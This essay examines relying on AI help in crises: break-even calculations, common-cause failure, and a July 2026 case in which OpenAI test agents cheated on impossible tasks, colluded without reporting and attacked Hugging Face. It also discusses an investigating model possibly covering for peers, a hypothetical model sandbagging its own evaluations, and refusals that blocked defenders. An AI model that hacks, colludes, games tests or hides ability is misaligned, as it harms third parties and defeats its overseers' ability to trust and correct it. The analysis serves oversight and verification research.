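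Dependence on electricity is tolerable partly because people notice when the power fails. By contrast, Shelby describes a credit-scoring model that keeps answering promptly while its decisions get worse, because the applicants have changed and nobody is checking whether it is still right. For dependence on AI to be as tolerable, users would need regular checks on its answers as well as an alarm for outages.

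Electricity has backups that fail for different reasons than the grid does, so a hospital's diesel generator keeps working when the grid goes down. A second AI model is a similar backup if one company has an outage, but perhaps not if a failure affects both models.

Enough people must also remain able to repair or replace the technology. Engineers still understand power stations, even though most customers don't. Fan argues that societies have recovered from technological change mainly through education, with schools moving on to harder thinking as machines took over simpler thinking. Students now hand some of that harder thinking to AI. In Anthropic's data on about 575,000 student conversations, 39.8 per cent involved creating something and 30.2 per cent involved analysis. Fan stresses that nobody yet knows whether this weakens learning across a population.

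The hardest condition for AI to meet is that an emergency that calls for its help shouldn't also give people reason to distrust that help. A storm can cut off a hospital's power when it has the most patients, but the storm gives staff no reason to suspect that the generator will work against them. An attack by AI agents, like the one on Hugging Face in July, creates both an urgent need for AI help and a reason to distrust it.

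Some kinds of AI help come close to meeting these conditions. An endoscopist using software that marks polyps still looks at the same picture and can carry on without the software, and even the Polish study found a drop of only six percentage points. An AI that runs a company's whole response to intrusions is much further from meeting them, especially if the company has let its security team shrink and has never tried working a day without the AI.

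## Calculating when faster response outweighs dependence

A team that has timed its response with AI and after losing AI can put the two results into one small calculation. The version below is an illustration with invented numbers, not a published result. It uses four quantities:

- T₀, the response time before the team adopted AI;
- Tₐ, the response time with AI;
- T_f, the fallback time;
- q, the probability that the team loses AI help in the crisis.

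After adoption, the expected response time is

E = (1 − q)Tₐ + qT_f

which is shorter than T₀ when

q < (T₀ − Tₐ) / (T_f − Tₐ)

The software team's 20-day repair fell to about nine days with AI. If the team would now need 40 days without the AI, adoption saves 11 days when the AI is available and adds 20 days when it isn't. Adoption leaves the expected repair time unchanged when q, the probability that the AI is unavailable, is 11/31, or about 35 per cent. If q is 10 per cent, the expected repair time falls from 20 days to 12.1.

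The result depends heavily on the fallback time. If the team could still do the work by hand in 20 days, AI would shorten the expected response at any q below 100 per cent. If the team needed 100 days, AI would shorten the expected response only at q below 12 per cent.

### Why the average can mislead

An average response time doesn't show how often the team meets its deadline. Suppose the team always finished on day 20 before adopting AI. Now it finishes on day 9 with AI and on day 40 without it, and it has to work without AI with probability q. If the deadline is day 25, adoption harms the team, which always finished in time before and now misses the deadline with probability q. If the deadline is day 12, adoption helps, because the team never finished in time before and now does with probability 1 − q.

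Over many crises, the result depends on which deadlines are common. Suppose q is 25 per cent, and 20 of every 100 crises have a 12-day deadline while the other 80 have a 25-day deadline. AI cuts the average response from 20 days to about 17, but the team meets 75 deadlines instead of 80.

To meet more deadlines than before, the team needs q to be below a/(a + b), where a is the share of crises in which only the AI-assisted response is fast enough, and b is the share in which the old response was fast enough but the fallback is not. With 20 crises of the first kind and 80 of the second, the limit is 20 per cent, well below the 35 per cent calculated from the average. This treats every missed deadline as equally bad. If the 12-day crises did five times as much damage as the others, the limit would rise to about 56 per cent.

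### What practice is worth

If the team practises without AI often enough to keep its fallback time at 22 days, the break-even rises to 11/13, or about 85 per cent, and the team always meets a 25-day deadline. Without drills, a better AI model that cut the AI-assisted response from nine days to five would raise the break-even only to 43 per cent.

The table gives the share of crises in which the team finishes in time if q is 10 per cent.

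| Deadline | Before AI | With AI, no drills | With AI and drills |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 days | 0% | 90% | 90% |
| 25 days | 100% | 90% | 100% |

The drills are worth having because they prevent every failure at the 25-day deadline, even though at this q they shorten the expected response by just 1.8 days. They don't help with the 12-day deadline, which people working by hand could never meet.

The 22 days must come from a drill and not from a plan, which could describe what Shelby calls a "fictional" fallback.

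Practice also takes time. If the team did a quarter of its ordinary repairs by hand, at 22 days each, its average repair would take about 12 days instead of nine, so it would lose roughly three of the 11 days it had gained.

How much practice a team needs is uncertain, but economic models support Bainbridge's point that more reliable machines call for more of it. Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, model a firm that decides how far to keep a worker involved in tasks that AI usually does better. In their model, the worker's skill holds steady when the share of work that involves the worker is

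h = γ / (φπ + γ)

where π is the probability that the AI fails, φ is the rate at which the worker learns and γ is the rate at which skill fades. With the rates from one of their numerical examples (φ = 0.5 and γ = 0.3), the worker must take part in 57 per cent of the work if the AI fails 45 per cent of the time. If the AI fails only 10 per cent of the time, the share rises to 86 per cent, because the worker has fewer failures to learn from.

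Singh and colleagues find, however, that a firm whose workers can't leave involves them less as it expects AI to become more reliable, because it expects to need them less often. If workers can leave, some of the benefit of their training goes to other employers.

These percentages depend on how people learn. *The Institutional Window* (2026) considers whether people also learn by checking correct AI answers. If checking taught half as much as handling a failure, the 86 per cent in the example would fall to 52 per cent. But the paper also cites evidence that people judge cases less well when they can see an AI suggestion.

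A little practice may also have no lasting benefit. In the *Three Ceilings* (2026) model, skill eventually falls to its minimum if practice stays even slightly below the threshold, so a firm should either practise just enough to reach it or give up the fallback. Real skills probably fade less neatly, but a yearly drill could still be too rare to help.

*The enrichment paradox* (2026) reports a more encouraging result from a simulation, in which taking a highly capable AI away a quarter of the time raised remaining human capability from 0.127 to 0.346 on the simulation's scale. The improvement ranged from 1.2 to 11 times under other assumptions. Nobody seems to have published a field measurement of how much drills shorten an organisation's fallback time, so the 22 days is a target for a team to test.

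### The chance of losing help in this crisis

A provider's record of outages can help a team estimate how often it will lose AI on an ordinary day, but it may not be a reliable guide to q. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) classifies 156 serious incidents in services that run language models, and *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) finds that infrastructure was the main cause of such incidents at Microsoft.

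The calculation requires the probability of losing AI help given that the crisis has happened. For a burst water main, this may be nearly the same as the overall probability of losing help. For a crisis that AI has caused, the two can differ greatly, because the event that creates the need for help can also make that help unavailable. Hugging Face found this when the first models it tried refused the work.

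Suppose 80 per cent of a team's crises have nothing to do with AI, and it loses help in 2 per cent of those. AI causes the other 20 per cent, and the team loses help in half of them. Overall, q is 11.6 per cent, which is below the break-even of 35 per cent. The expected response is 12.6 days. But in the crises that AI causes, the expected response is 24.5 days, which is slower than before the team adopted AI.

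The team can't easily solve this by using AI only for the other crises. If daily use of AI has weakened the team's skills or led it to cut staff, it will respond more slowly whenever it works without AI. It therefore has to decide whether responding faster to most crises is worth responding more slowly to the ones AI causes, which may be the most harmful.

Nuclear engineers face a similar problem when they estimate how often backup equipment fails together. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates failures by cause. For one type of failure in motor-driven pumps, about 1.1 per cent of all failure events disable two pumps together, compared with about 3.5 per cent of those caused by the environment, such as fire or extreme temperatures. An engineer who used the overall average during a fire would underestimate the chance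 that a failure disables two pumps together by a factor of about three.

Separating events by cause leaves fewer in each group. Ma and colleagues consider the estimates by cause more uncertain and, for general use, prefer a set that separates types of equipment instead. Data are even scarcer for AI users, because few organisations have been through even one crisis caused by AI.

### When the backup fails too

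A second AI model lowers q only to the extent that it fails separately from the first. When several components fail for the same reason, engineers call it a common-cause failure. They usually estimate such failures with the beta-factor model, which *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) describes as still the default in safety standards such as IEC 61508. In this model, beta (β) is the share of a component's failures that disable the whole group, and the rest affect only that component.

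If each of two AI models is unavailable or untrustworthy in a fraction p of crises, the chance of losing both is approximately

βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The first term covers failures with a shared cause, and the second covers separate failures that coincide. Suppose p is 10 per cent. If the failures were independent, the team would lose both models in 1 per cent of crises. If β is 0.46, it loses both in about 4.9 per cent, so when the first model has failed, there is almost an even chance that the second has too.

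The value of 0.46 comes from *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026). They start from an earlier finding that nine AI judges from seven model families were worth about two independent votes. If each pair of n judges has a correlation of ρ, the group is worth n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges, so the finding implies a correlation of about 0.44. Assuming that each judge misses 10 per cent of faults, they convert this correlation into a beta of 0.46. They report that the expected beta under IEC 61508 is 0.005 to 0.05 for diverse programmable electronics.

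They call this transfer from engineering "indicative, not established". The 0.46 is the highest beta that fits the pair of figures, and the judges were rating text, not responding to an emergency. Judges may share blind spots because they learned from similar data, whereas two models may become unavailable together because they use the same data centre or a government suspends both. Beta could be very different for shared blind spots and simultaneous outages.

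Shared failure also isn't inevitable. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which three models read the official hazard statements for nine chemicals, ten times each, and their answers were decided by majority vote. The vote failed once in 90 runs, somewhat less often than predicted by a calculation that assumed independent failures. But the best of the three models never failed, so adding the other two did not help in this small test.

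Tunctürk and colleagues also point out that the mechanism for combining answers can fail, and that adding models can't make the system more reliable than this mechanism. The same applies to software that connects an organisation to its AI suppliers, such as the interface Shelby recommends putting in front of AI models to make a provider easier to replace. If this interface failed in 5 per cent of crises, a team with two models would lose help in about 9.7 per cent, almost as often as a team with one model and no interface.

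A weaker backup can therefore be better than a strong one that shares the first model's faults. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) makes this argument about AI safety techniques, and recommends that researchers often favour those that fail for different reasons over more reliable ones that fail together. In the example, a backup that failed in 20 per cent of crises for unrelated reasons would leave the team without help in only 2 per cent.

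### What the calculation leaves out

The formula makes adoption look worse than it is because it treats AI help as either fully available or gone. A team that loses its best model may still have a weaker one. If that were true in half of all losses and the weaker model allowed a repair in 15 days, the expected response time at a q of 10 per cent would fall from 12.1 days to about 10.9.

Leaving out harmful help has the opposite effect. Suppose the AI produces a fix on day 9, but the team discovers that it doesn't work and starts again by hand. The repair then takes 49 days instead of 40, and if every failure were like this, the break-even would fall from 35 per cent to 27.5. If the team never discovers the fault, it believes it has a working remedy when it has none. No value of q can represent that case, because q covers only the help a team knows it has lost.

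Crises can also arrive together. A team that needs 40 days to do one repair by hand would need 80 days to do two. An outage that affects many organisations could make even a single repair take 80 days, because they would all be trying to hire the same contractors. With a fallback time of 80 days, the break-even is 15 per cent.

The average outage rate is almost irrelevant against an intelligent opponent. Suppose AI help is unavailable for only three days a year. An attacker who can see when it is down and is able to wait will strike on one of those days, and one who can cause an outage doesn't have to wait. In either case q is close to 100 per cent, and the team's response time is its fallback time. Drills would then save the team 18 days in every attack instead of an average of 1.8.

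### Which inputs anyone has measured

The response times with and without AI are the easiest to measure, since an organisation can record them in its normal work. The 20 and nine days used here are invented, and the published figures on AI-assisted patching leave out the time users take to install the patch. The fallback time can also be measured, but the published trials of withdrawing AI timed or scored individuals, not whole organisations responding to an emergency, so the 40 days is a guess.

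No one seems to have measured q for a crisis caused by AI, and the only evidence for beta is indirect and comes from AI judges. Deadlines are also guesses, because defenders often learn them only afterwards, as they did when attackers tried to use the PHP flaws four days before the planned patch.

An organisation that doesn't know q can still use the formula by calculating the break-even value and asking whether q could plausibly be higher. In a crisis that AI caused, two sensible people could disagree about whether q exceeds 35 per cent. They would disagree less often about whether it exceeds 85 per cent, so drills also make the decision less sensitive to q, which nobody has measured.

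## Using AI to investigate AI: the Hugging Face breach of July 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face is the best-documented crisis so far in which people needed AI's help while AI was the suspect. In July 2026, Hugging Face used AI to detect and trace intruders it could not identify. Later that month, three outside researchers began using AI to work out why OpenAI's agents had attacked, relying on a model that had taken part in the attack.

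The agents came from an OpenAI test of how well its models could break into software, for which the company had switched off the safeguards that normally block such work. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) explain in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that some of the tasks were impossible by mistake, and that the agents given those tasks looked for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those went on to attack Hugging Face. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's August technical report.

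| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool at OpenAI raises an alert about the test, and staff let the test continue |
| 11 July | Agents first run code on Hugging Face's servers |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts the agents off |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 20 July | The two companies compare evidence and find that it matches |
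| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models carried out the attack |
| 29 July | The outside researchers begin work at OpenAI |

### How Hugging Face traced the intruders

Hugging Face was already using a language model to sort real warnings from the daily noise in its security data. This system raised the alarm when several signals turned out to fit together. Writing for the security training organisation SANS, Rob T. Lee explains that each early probe was too weak on its own for staff to follow up. A system that judged every signal separately could easily have missed the attack.

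Even so, the alarm came too late to keep the agents out of Hugging Face's internal systems. According to OpenAI, the agents went from running code on one machine to administrative control across several groups of servers in under 13 hours. They first ran code on a Saturday afternoon, and Hugging Face cut them off on Monday. The company has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week. This suggests that part of the delay was in reaching a person, which a better AI model would not have fixed.

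The damage was limited. Hugging Face reports in its technical timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), that the agents read only five customer datasets, all apparently connected with the test. OpenAI adds that they downloaded four private code repositories. But the defenders were not solely responsible for limiting the damage. The agents were trying to pass a test rather than cause damage, and Wijk and colleagues found that many had stopped running by the morning of 12 July, a day before Hugging Face shut them out.

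Hugging Face ran its own AI agents over the attack log to find out what the intruding agents had done. Its agents rebuilt the sequence of events, listed the credentials the intruders had touched, and separated real damage from decoys. The later timeline covers about 17,600 actions. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes the company as calling it "impractical" to rebuild the actions by hand.

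The company's claim that AI did in hours what usually takes days is believable. At roughly one minute per action, 17,600 actions would take 293 hours, or nearly four working days for a team of ten. But the claim is the company's own estimate, and nobody timed people doing the same work without AI. The company also gives no separate figure for the time staff lost on models that refused.

The log analysis probably did little to end the intrusion. Hugging Face was already working to stop the attack when it obtained some of the logs, which came from an outside server the agents had been using. The analysis was more useful for deciding what to repair afterwards.

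Hugging Face did not rely entirely on the AI for that either. Lee reports that the company rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies, because leftover test code looked just like the tools intruders use to hide. Rebuilding is slow, but it protects against gaps in the AI's analysis.

Some outside evidence suggests that the response had identified the right things. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files their agents had stored. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials by the time OpenAI passed them on. Both companies had also found the same outside account. They could compare these details without trusting each other's AI.

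Hugging Face was less accurate about who had attacked and why. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) reports that chief executive Clem Delangue believed the company had stopped the attack before "the initiating humans" got involved. A day later, OpenAI revealed that no human had ordered the attack. Hugging Face also inferred that the agents' goal was to steal the test answers. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that the agents' main goal was to learn how the test was scored, since many were already sure their tasks were impossible. Hugging Face had only a record of the agents' actions, so more accurate log analysis might not have corrected either mistake.

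### Why the first models refused

To analyse the log, Hugging Face had to send a model large amounts of real attack code. It first tried hosted models, which run on their developers' servers, but these blocked the requests. The company complained that their safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". It did not name the models in its disclosure, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, identifies them as Claude Opus and Claude Fable. Co-founder Thomas Wolf later said the company had tried several models before turning to an open one, according to ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla*.

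The developers had reasons to be strict. A criminal who wants to improve attack code may send a model the same text as a defender who wants to understand it. In June the US government had blocked distribution of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after reports that users could get around Fable's safeguards on hacking. A developer that let an attacker's request through a few weeks later could have had its models blocked too.

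One solution is to give approved defenders more help, as OpenAI does through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme. OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that it had admitted Hugging Face, but the announcement came eight days after Hugging Face had cut the agents off.

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, drew the broader conclusion from the refusals that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models would do anyway. Delangue told Forlini that open models had let his team work "without asking anyone's permission". His company's business is built around open models, so he has an interest in that conclusion. Hugging Face was more moderate in its disclosure, where it said it was not arguing against safeguards on hosted models.

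Sacks's argument is weaker because the attackers were American models running without their usual safeguards. Wijk and colleagues did not test whether OpenAI's filters would have prevented the attack, but they think the filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. Safeguards like the ones that delayed Hugging Face's staff during the investigation might therefore have prevented the attack.

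Refusals also affect routine security work. LeMagIT's *HugginFace montre comment les garde-fous des LLM nuisent à leur utilité* reports that some of Anthropic's Opus models seem to have become more restrictive when analysts ask them to take apart malicious software. Anna Pham of the security company Huntress gave the same analysis task to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and to Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Claude was faster, but Kimi found a technical clue that Claude missed. One task isn't enough to rank the two models, but it shows that an open model isn't always a poor substitute.

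### Choosing a model without knowing the attacker

Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai had released about a month earlier, and ran it on its own machines. This kept the attack data and stolen credentials inside the company and meant that no supplier could refuse the work or suspend the account.

But the company did not know which model the attacker had used. Its disclosure said it could have been a hosted model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an open-weight model without safeguards. GLM-5.2, which the company used in its investigation, was an obvious candidate because it was among the most capable open-weight models of the time. The company could not rule out that the attacker had used it too.

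Whether this would have mattered depends on why the attack happened. If a criminal had been using GLM-5.2 as a tool, defenders could use it as one too. Hugging Face believed at the time that humans were behind the attack, so its choice was reasonable. If the model had attacked for reasons of its own, a second copy might have had the same inclinations. The copies would not have shared memories, but the second would have been reading logs full of text that the first had written, and it might have read them too sympathetically or even followed instructions in them.

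A model from a different company would also have been open to suspicion. In May, METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, had published a report on 44 incidents in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* lists Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI as participants in the report.

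The attackers turned out to be GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available OpenAI model, and a more capable research model that OpenAI had not released. If Hugging Face had tried GPT-5.6 Sol and the model had agreed to help, the company would have unknowingly asked it to investigate its own attack.

### Six days at OpenAI

The outside researchers used a model in their investigation that they knew had taken part in the attack. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They wanted to know what the agents had been thinking, how they had worked together and whether they had tried to conceal what they did.

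They had two main sources. One was a copy of the message board the agents had set up, with about 1.2 million entries that made up more than 70,000 messages and files. The other was about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the fragments of words that language models process.

If the average transcript was two million tokens long, it would contain about 1.5 million words. Three people reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would get through about 2.2 million words in six days, which is fewer than two transcripts. Reading all 1,300 would take them more than 20 years.

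Wijk and colleagues therefore gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which often managed hierarchies of other agents. The agents searched the material for patterns and picked out passages for the researchers to read. They produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which were often hard to follow and did not always highlight the most important findings. The researchers checked what they could by hand but admit that they had to defer to the agents "to a substantial extent".

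The researchers ran into the same obstacle as Hugging Face. OpenAI's filters at first interfered with their work, even though OpenAI had invited them to work in its offices. OpenAI then let them use GPT-5.6 Sol without the filters, which they describe as crucial. Hugging Face had nobody at its suppliers who could lift the filters for it during the attack.

Wijk and colleagues believe that a similar investigation in the same time would have been "completely infeasible" without AI help. They also think that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the AI agents' errors and written much more useful reports.

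### What the researchers could not rule out

Wijk and colleagues describe three ways in which their reliance on GPT-5.6 Sol could have misled them. The first is ordinary error. While preparing an early chart, one agent missed a large amount of data, and the researchers did not notice for some time. Another agent invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The researchers expect other mistakes remain.

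Some results also depended heavily on how the researchers defined what the model should look for. The model's count implied that at least 20 per cent of the agents were interested in one kind of misconduct, while earlier counts with looser criteria gave about 50 per cent. People can easily misread material this strange too. Until their third visit, the researchers thought a recurring term in the messages referred to a stage of a joint project, but it was an agent's name.

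The second problem is that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying. In one case, an attacking agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with a harmless-sounding description. The agent that analysed this did not make clear that the behaviour was malicious and deceptive. When the researchers had a second agent review the case, it suggested that the first analysis might have been too harsh, because other agents had approved the change and the attacker might have believed that its owner had approved it too.

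This is a small example of a shared failure. The second opinion came from the same model and was even more lenient than the first agent's. Wijk and colleagues have no specific evidence that either agent meant to mislead them, but they worry that the anecdotes the model chose may make the attackers' motives look better than they were, or their teamwork more impressive.

The third possibility is that GPT-5.6 Sol lied. It had knowingly taken part in forbidden activity alongside other agents, and reading about that cooperation might have made it more likely to cover for them. The researchers noticed no lies but are not confident they would have caught any. The attacking agents had also altered parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts, apparently only as small experiments, and the researchers could not rule out subtler changes.

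There was some reason to worry about loyalty between agents. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that only a handful of the roughly 1,200 agents considered telling OpenAI what was going on, and none did. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack as unethical but joined in partly because they were generally inclined to help their peers.

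This is weaker evidence about GPT-5.6 Sol than it seems, because that model accounted for only about 5 per cent of the attacking agents, and the unreleased research model for about 95 per cent. The attackers also had a test to pass and thought cheating would help, whereas the researchers had instructed the analysing agents to find misconduct. An agent might report its peers when asked, even if it would otherwise stay silent about them.

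### What OpenAI supplied

OpenAI provided the model, the data and the computing time for an investigation of its own agents. The researchers accepted no payment, but they used about $400,000 of free credits for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also limited how fast they could use the model, at first to 40 million tokens a minute and eventually to 400 million. If the transcripts were as long as assumed above, reading them all once would take 65 minutes at the first limit and less than seven at the final one.

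OpenAI also influenced what the researchers saw and what they could publish. It set the dates that the investigation covered. For the first two visits, it supplied about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the researchers pointed out how incomplete these were, OpenAI provided a larger set of 1,196. It could remove non-public information from the published report, and it allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version. The researchers state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where their report notes it.

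About a month before the report came out, METR published a list of what such an investigation needs. The table compares The Decoder's summary of that list with what the researchers got.

| What METR recommends | What the researchers had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Running every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol only, because OpenAI had locked the research model away |
| Complete transcripts | About 1,300, most of them with small gaps |
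| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine OpenAI researchers |
| Searching the training data | No, since the causes in training were outside the agreed scope |

OpenAI had good reason to restrict access to the main attacker, a model that had just broken into another company. But this prevented the researchers from testing whether it would do the same again in similar situations.

Wijk and colleagues also knew that a harsh report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They say this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions. OpenAI kept inviting them back and gave them more data when they asked, which a company determined to hide the truth would probably not have done.

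The researchers could hardly avoid depending on OpenAI for the data, because only OpenAI had it. In principle, they could have used a rival's model instead of OpenAI's to read the transcripts, but OpenAI would have had to let a competitor's system process its agents' private reasoning, some of which it would not let the researchers publish.

### What each side can claim

Optimists about AI assistance can point out that neither group went without it for long. Hugging Face lost its first choice of model but finished the job with another that nobody could withdraw. In terms of the earlier calculation, the refusals therefore did not push the company all the way back to its fallback time.

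The researchers' case for using AI is even stronger when judged only on speed. People had never been able to read 1,300 transcripts of this length in a few days, so using AI did not take away an ability they once had. But speed helps little if the AI produces a convincing report that leaves something out.

GPT-5.6 Sol helped produce a damning account of OpenAI's agents, including other copies of itself, which gives the hopeful side weak evidence that the model was honest. Hugging Face and OpenAI had already made the attack public, so a model biased toward protecting the agents could not have hidden it. Such a model could have protected them better by leaving out details that nobody else knew about.

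The report is therefore more reliable about what it found than about what it did not find. A person can read a quoted message and see that an agent proposed to cheat. When Wijk and colleagues report finding no instances of something, such as a successful attempt to delete messages, they depend much more on the model having searched properly and reported what it found.

Opponents can claim that the investigation confirms their main fear. Three researchers said at length that they distrusted a model, but still had to defer to it to finish. AI agents had also created the workload that made AI necessary. If the next incident involves ten times as many agents, investigators will need more AI to study it and will be able to check a smaller share of the results. This resembles the ratchet that *Superintelligence Strategy* describes, although one incident can't establish a trend.

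But the case does not show that a misaligned model misled anybody who relied on it. Nobody caught GLM-5.2 or GPT-5.6 Sol deceiving its users, and nobody tested how likely users were to notice deception. The researchers could have partly tested this by hiding a few invented incidents in the transcripts and counting how many the model reported. Even then, a model that recognised the invented incidents could have reported those and concealed the real ones.

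OpenAI's delay fits neither side's argument well. On 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI's staff to unusual network activity. They traced it to agents in the test, which were using a software store as a message board and as a way into the network. The staff on call then advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July, staff found that the agents had taken control of the store and took it offline. OpenAI closed some of the gaps and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

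Faster analysis would not have helped much, because people already had the important facts and judged them not to be urgent. OpenAI accepts that some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response, and reports that the leaders responsible for such incidents did not yet understand the significance of the agents' messages. Nobody had lost the ability to manage without AI, and the same mistake could have happened at a company with no AI assistance.

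### Models that help to test themselves

Developers also rely on suspect models when there is no emergency. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes the model's safety tests, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that staff under time pressure had used the model to debug the software for its own evaluations and to analyse the results. Anthropic recognised that this could let a misaligned model influence the tests meant to measure it.

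Such a model could hide some of its ability by leaving a fault partly unrepaired. Suppose a test contains 200 dangerous tasks, and a software fault makes 30 of them impossible to complete. An engineer asks the model to find out why its score is so low. If the model repairs 20 and reports that the other 10 are simply hard, its score will understate what it can do, and the engineer will have a plausible explanation. An honest model could make the same mistake, so finding the error later would not prove bad intent.

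OpenAI does something similar, though less directly. Since the attack, it has used its own models to search for weaknesses in critical parts of its infrastructure, as part of a review of the research environment from which its agents escaped. This makes sense because those agents found weaknesses that its staff had missed. But if the model doing the search did not report one, later models might be able to exploit it.

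Hugging Face had intruders in its systems and could not postpone its investigation. A developer testing an unreleased model can usually wait, because the deadline is mostly its own release date. If the developer lets the model work on its own tests to save a few weeks, it takes a risk for convenience that Wijk and colleagues took because they saw no other way to do the work.

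## Which forms of help can be checked when the model is not trusted

A team that distrusts a model can still use some of its work. If the model suggests a password for a locked file, the team can try it and see whether the file opens, whatever the model's aims. There is no such test for advice to evacuate a town. Most help falls between these cases, and a planner can sort it by how people would check it: running a checking program, reproducing a finding, waiting for events, redoing much of the work, or finding out what an action has already done.

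### Proofs and programs that a computer can check

Lean is a programming language in which people and AI models write mathematical proofs that a computer can check. They first state the theorem in Lean and then write the proof as a series of steps. A small program called the kernel tests whether each step follows from the axioms and earlier results by fixed rules. The kernel applies the same test regardless of who wrote the proof, even if it was a misaligned model.

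This lets people accept proofs from contributors they know nothing about. Reservoir, an index of Lean projects, describes one that collected 2,349 verified proofs in under two weeks from eight people and an uncounted number of AI agents. In another project, Tau Ceti, AI models write all the formal mathematics while people direct and review the plans.

The kernel itself could contain a mistake, but it is small enough for experts to inspect, and other programmers have written independent checkers. Lean's 2026 timeline includes the launch of a public benchmark that compares these checkers.

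Lean's kernel can't check whether a theorem states what people wanted to prove. For example, subtraction on natural numbers never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. An author who forgets this can write a theorem that looks right but means something else. A misaligned model that writes both the theorem and the proof could do the same on purpose, and prove something easier than what people asked for.

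People still have to read a theorem's statement and the definitions it uses, but this is usually much less work than reading the proof. In August 2026 OpenAI published ten results in a 249-page document, with a formal proof of each that a computer can check, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026). A reader who trusts Lean's kernel, which checks the proofs, can concentrate on what the theorems state. SiliconANGLE (2026) adds that a mathematician also has to judge whether the results matter.

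It helps if people settle the theorem statement before the model starts on the proof. In *Updates*, the pseudonymous programmer gasstationmanager (2026) warns newcomers against trusting an AI-written proof merely because Lean accepts it, and recommends keeping the theorem statements in a separate folder and using software to compare the finished proof with them. Firsching, Lezeau and colleagues (2026) have built a public collection of 2,615 mathematical problems stated in Lean, of which 1,029 are open conjectures. To solve one of these, a model has to prove the statement already in the collection.

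Programmers can apply the same method to software by proving that a program has a stated property, such as never opening two valves at once. A proof covers every possible input, not just the ones somebody tests. Suppose a program takes a 64-bit number and misbehaves for exactly one value. A million random tests have about one chance in 18 trillion of hitting that value, but nobody could prove that the program always behaves correctly. The proof guarantees only the stated property, so a program proven never to open two valves at once can still switch off an alarm.

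### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts that an unreleased model had written on 372 problems. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the model had attempted roughly 4,000 problems. About 42 per cent of the main results came with Lean proofs, according to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026).

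OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI also corrected 14 others. It says it found the problems in an internal audit, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*.

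Lean's kernel would have rejected a proof that depended on such an error. Without a Lean proof, somebody has to find the error by reading. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is most concerned about the majority that lack Lean proofs. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still put the formalised share at about 42 per cent.

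Even the formalised results were not fully checked at first. Four days after the release, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reported that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. But confirming this is a much smaller task than checking hundreds of proofs line by line.

Lean also doesn't help mathematicians decide which results deserve their time. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found only seven notable, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Another mathematician found even the list of summaries overwhelming, at about 40 pages. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes an expert who could not follow a manuscript on a problem he knew well.

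Alex Townsend of Cornell University thinks OpenAI should have announced the formally verified manuscripts first. A team in a crisis could likewise act on machine-checked results first and hold the others until someone has read them.

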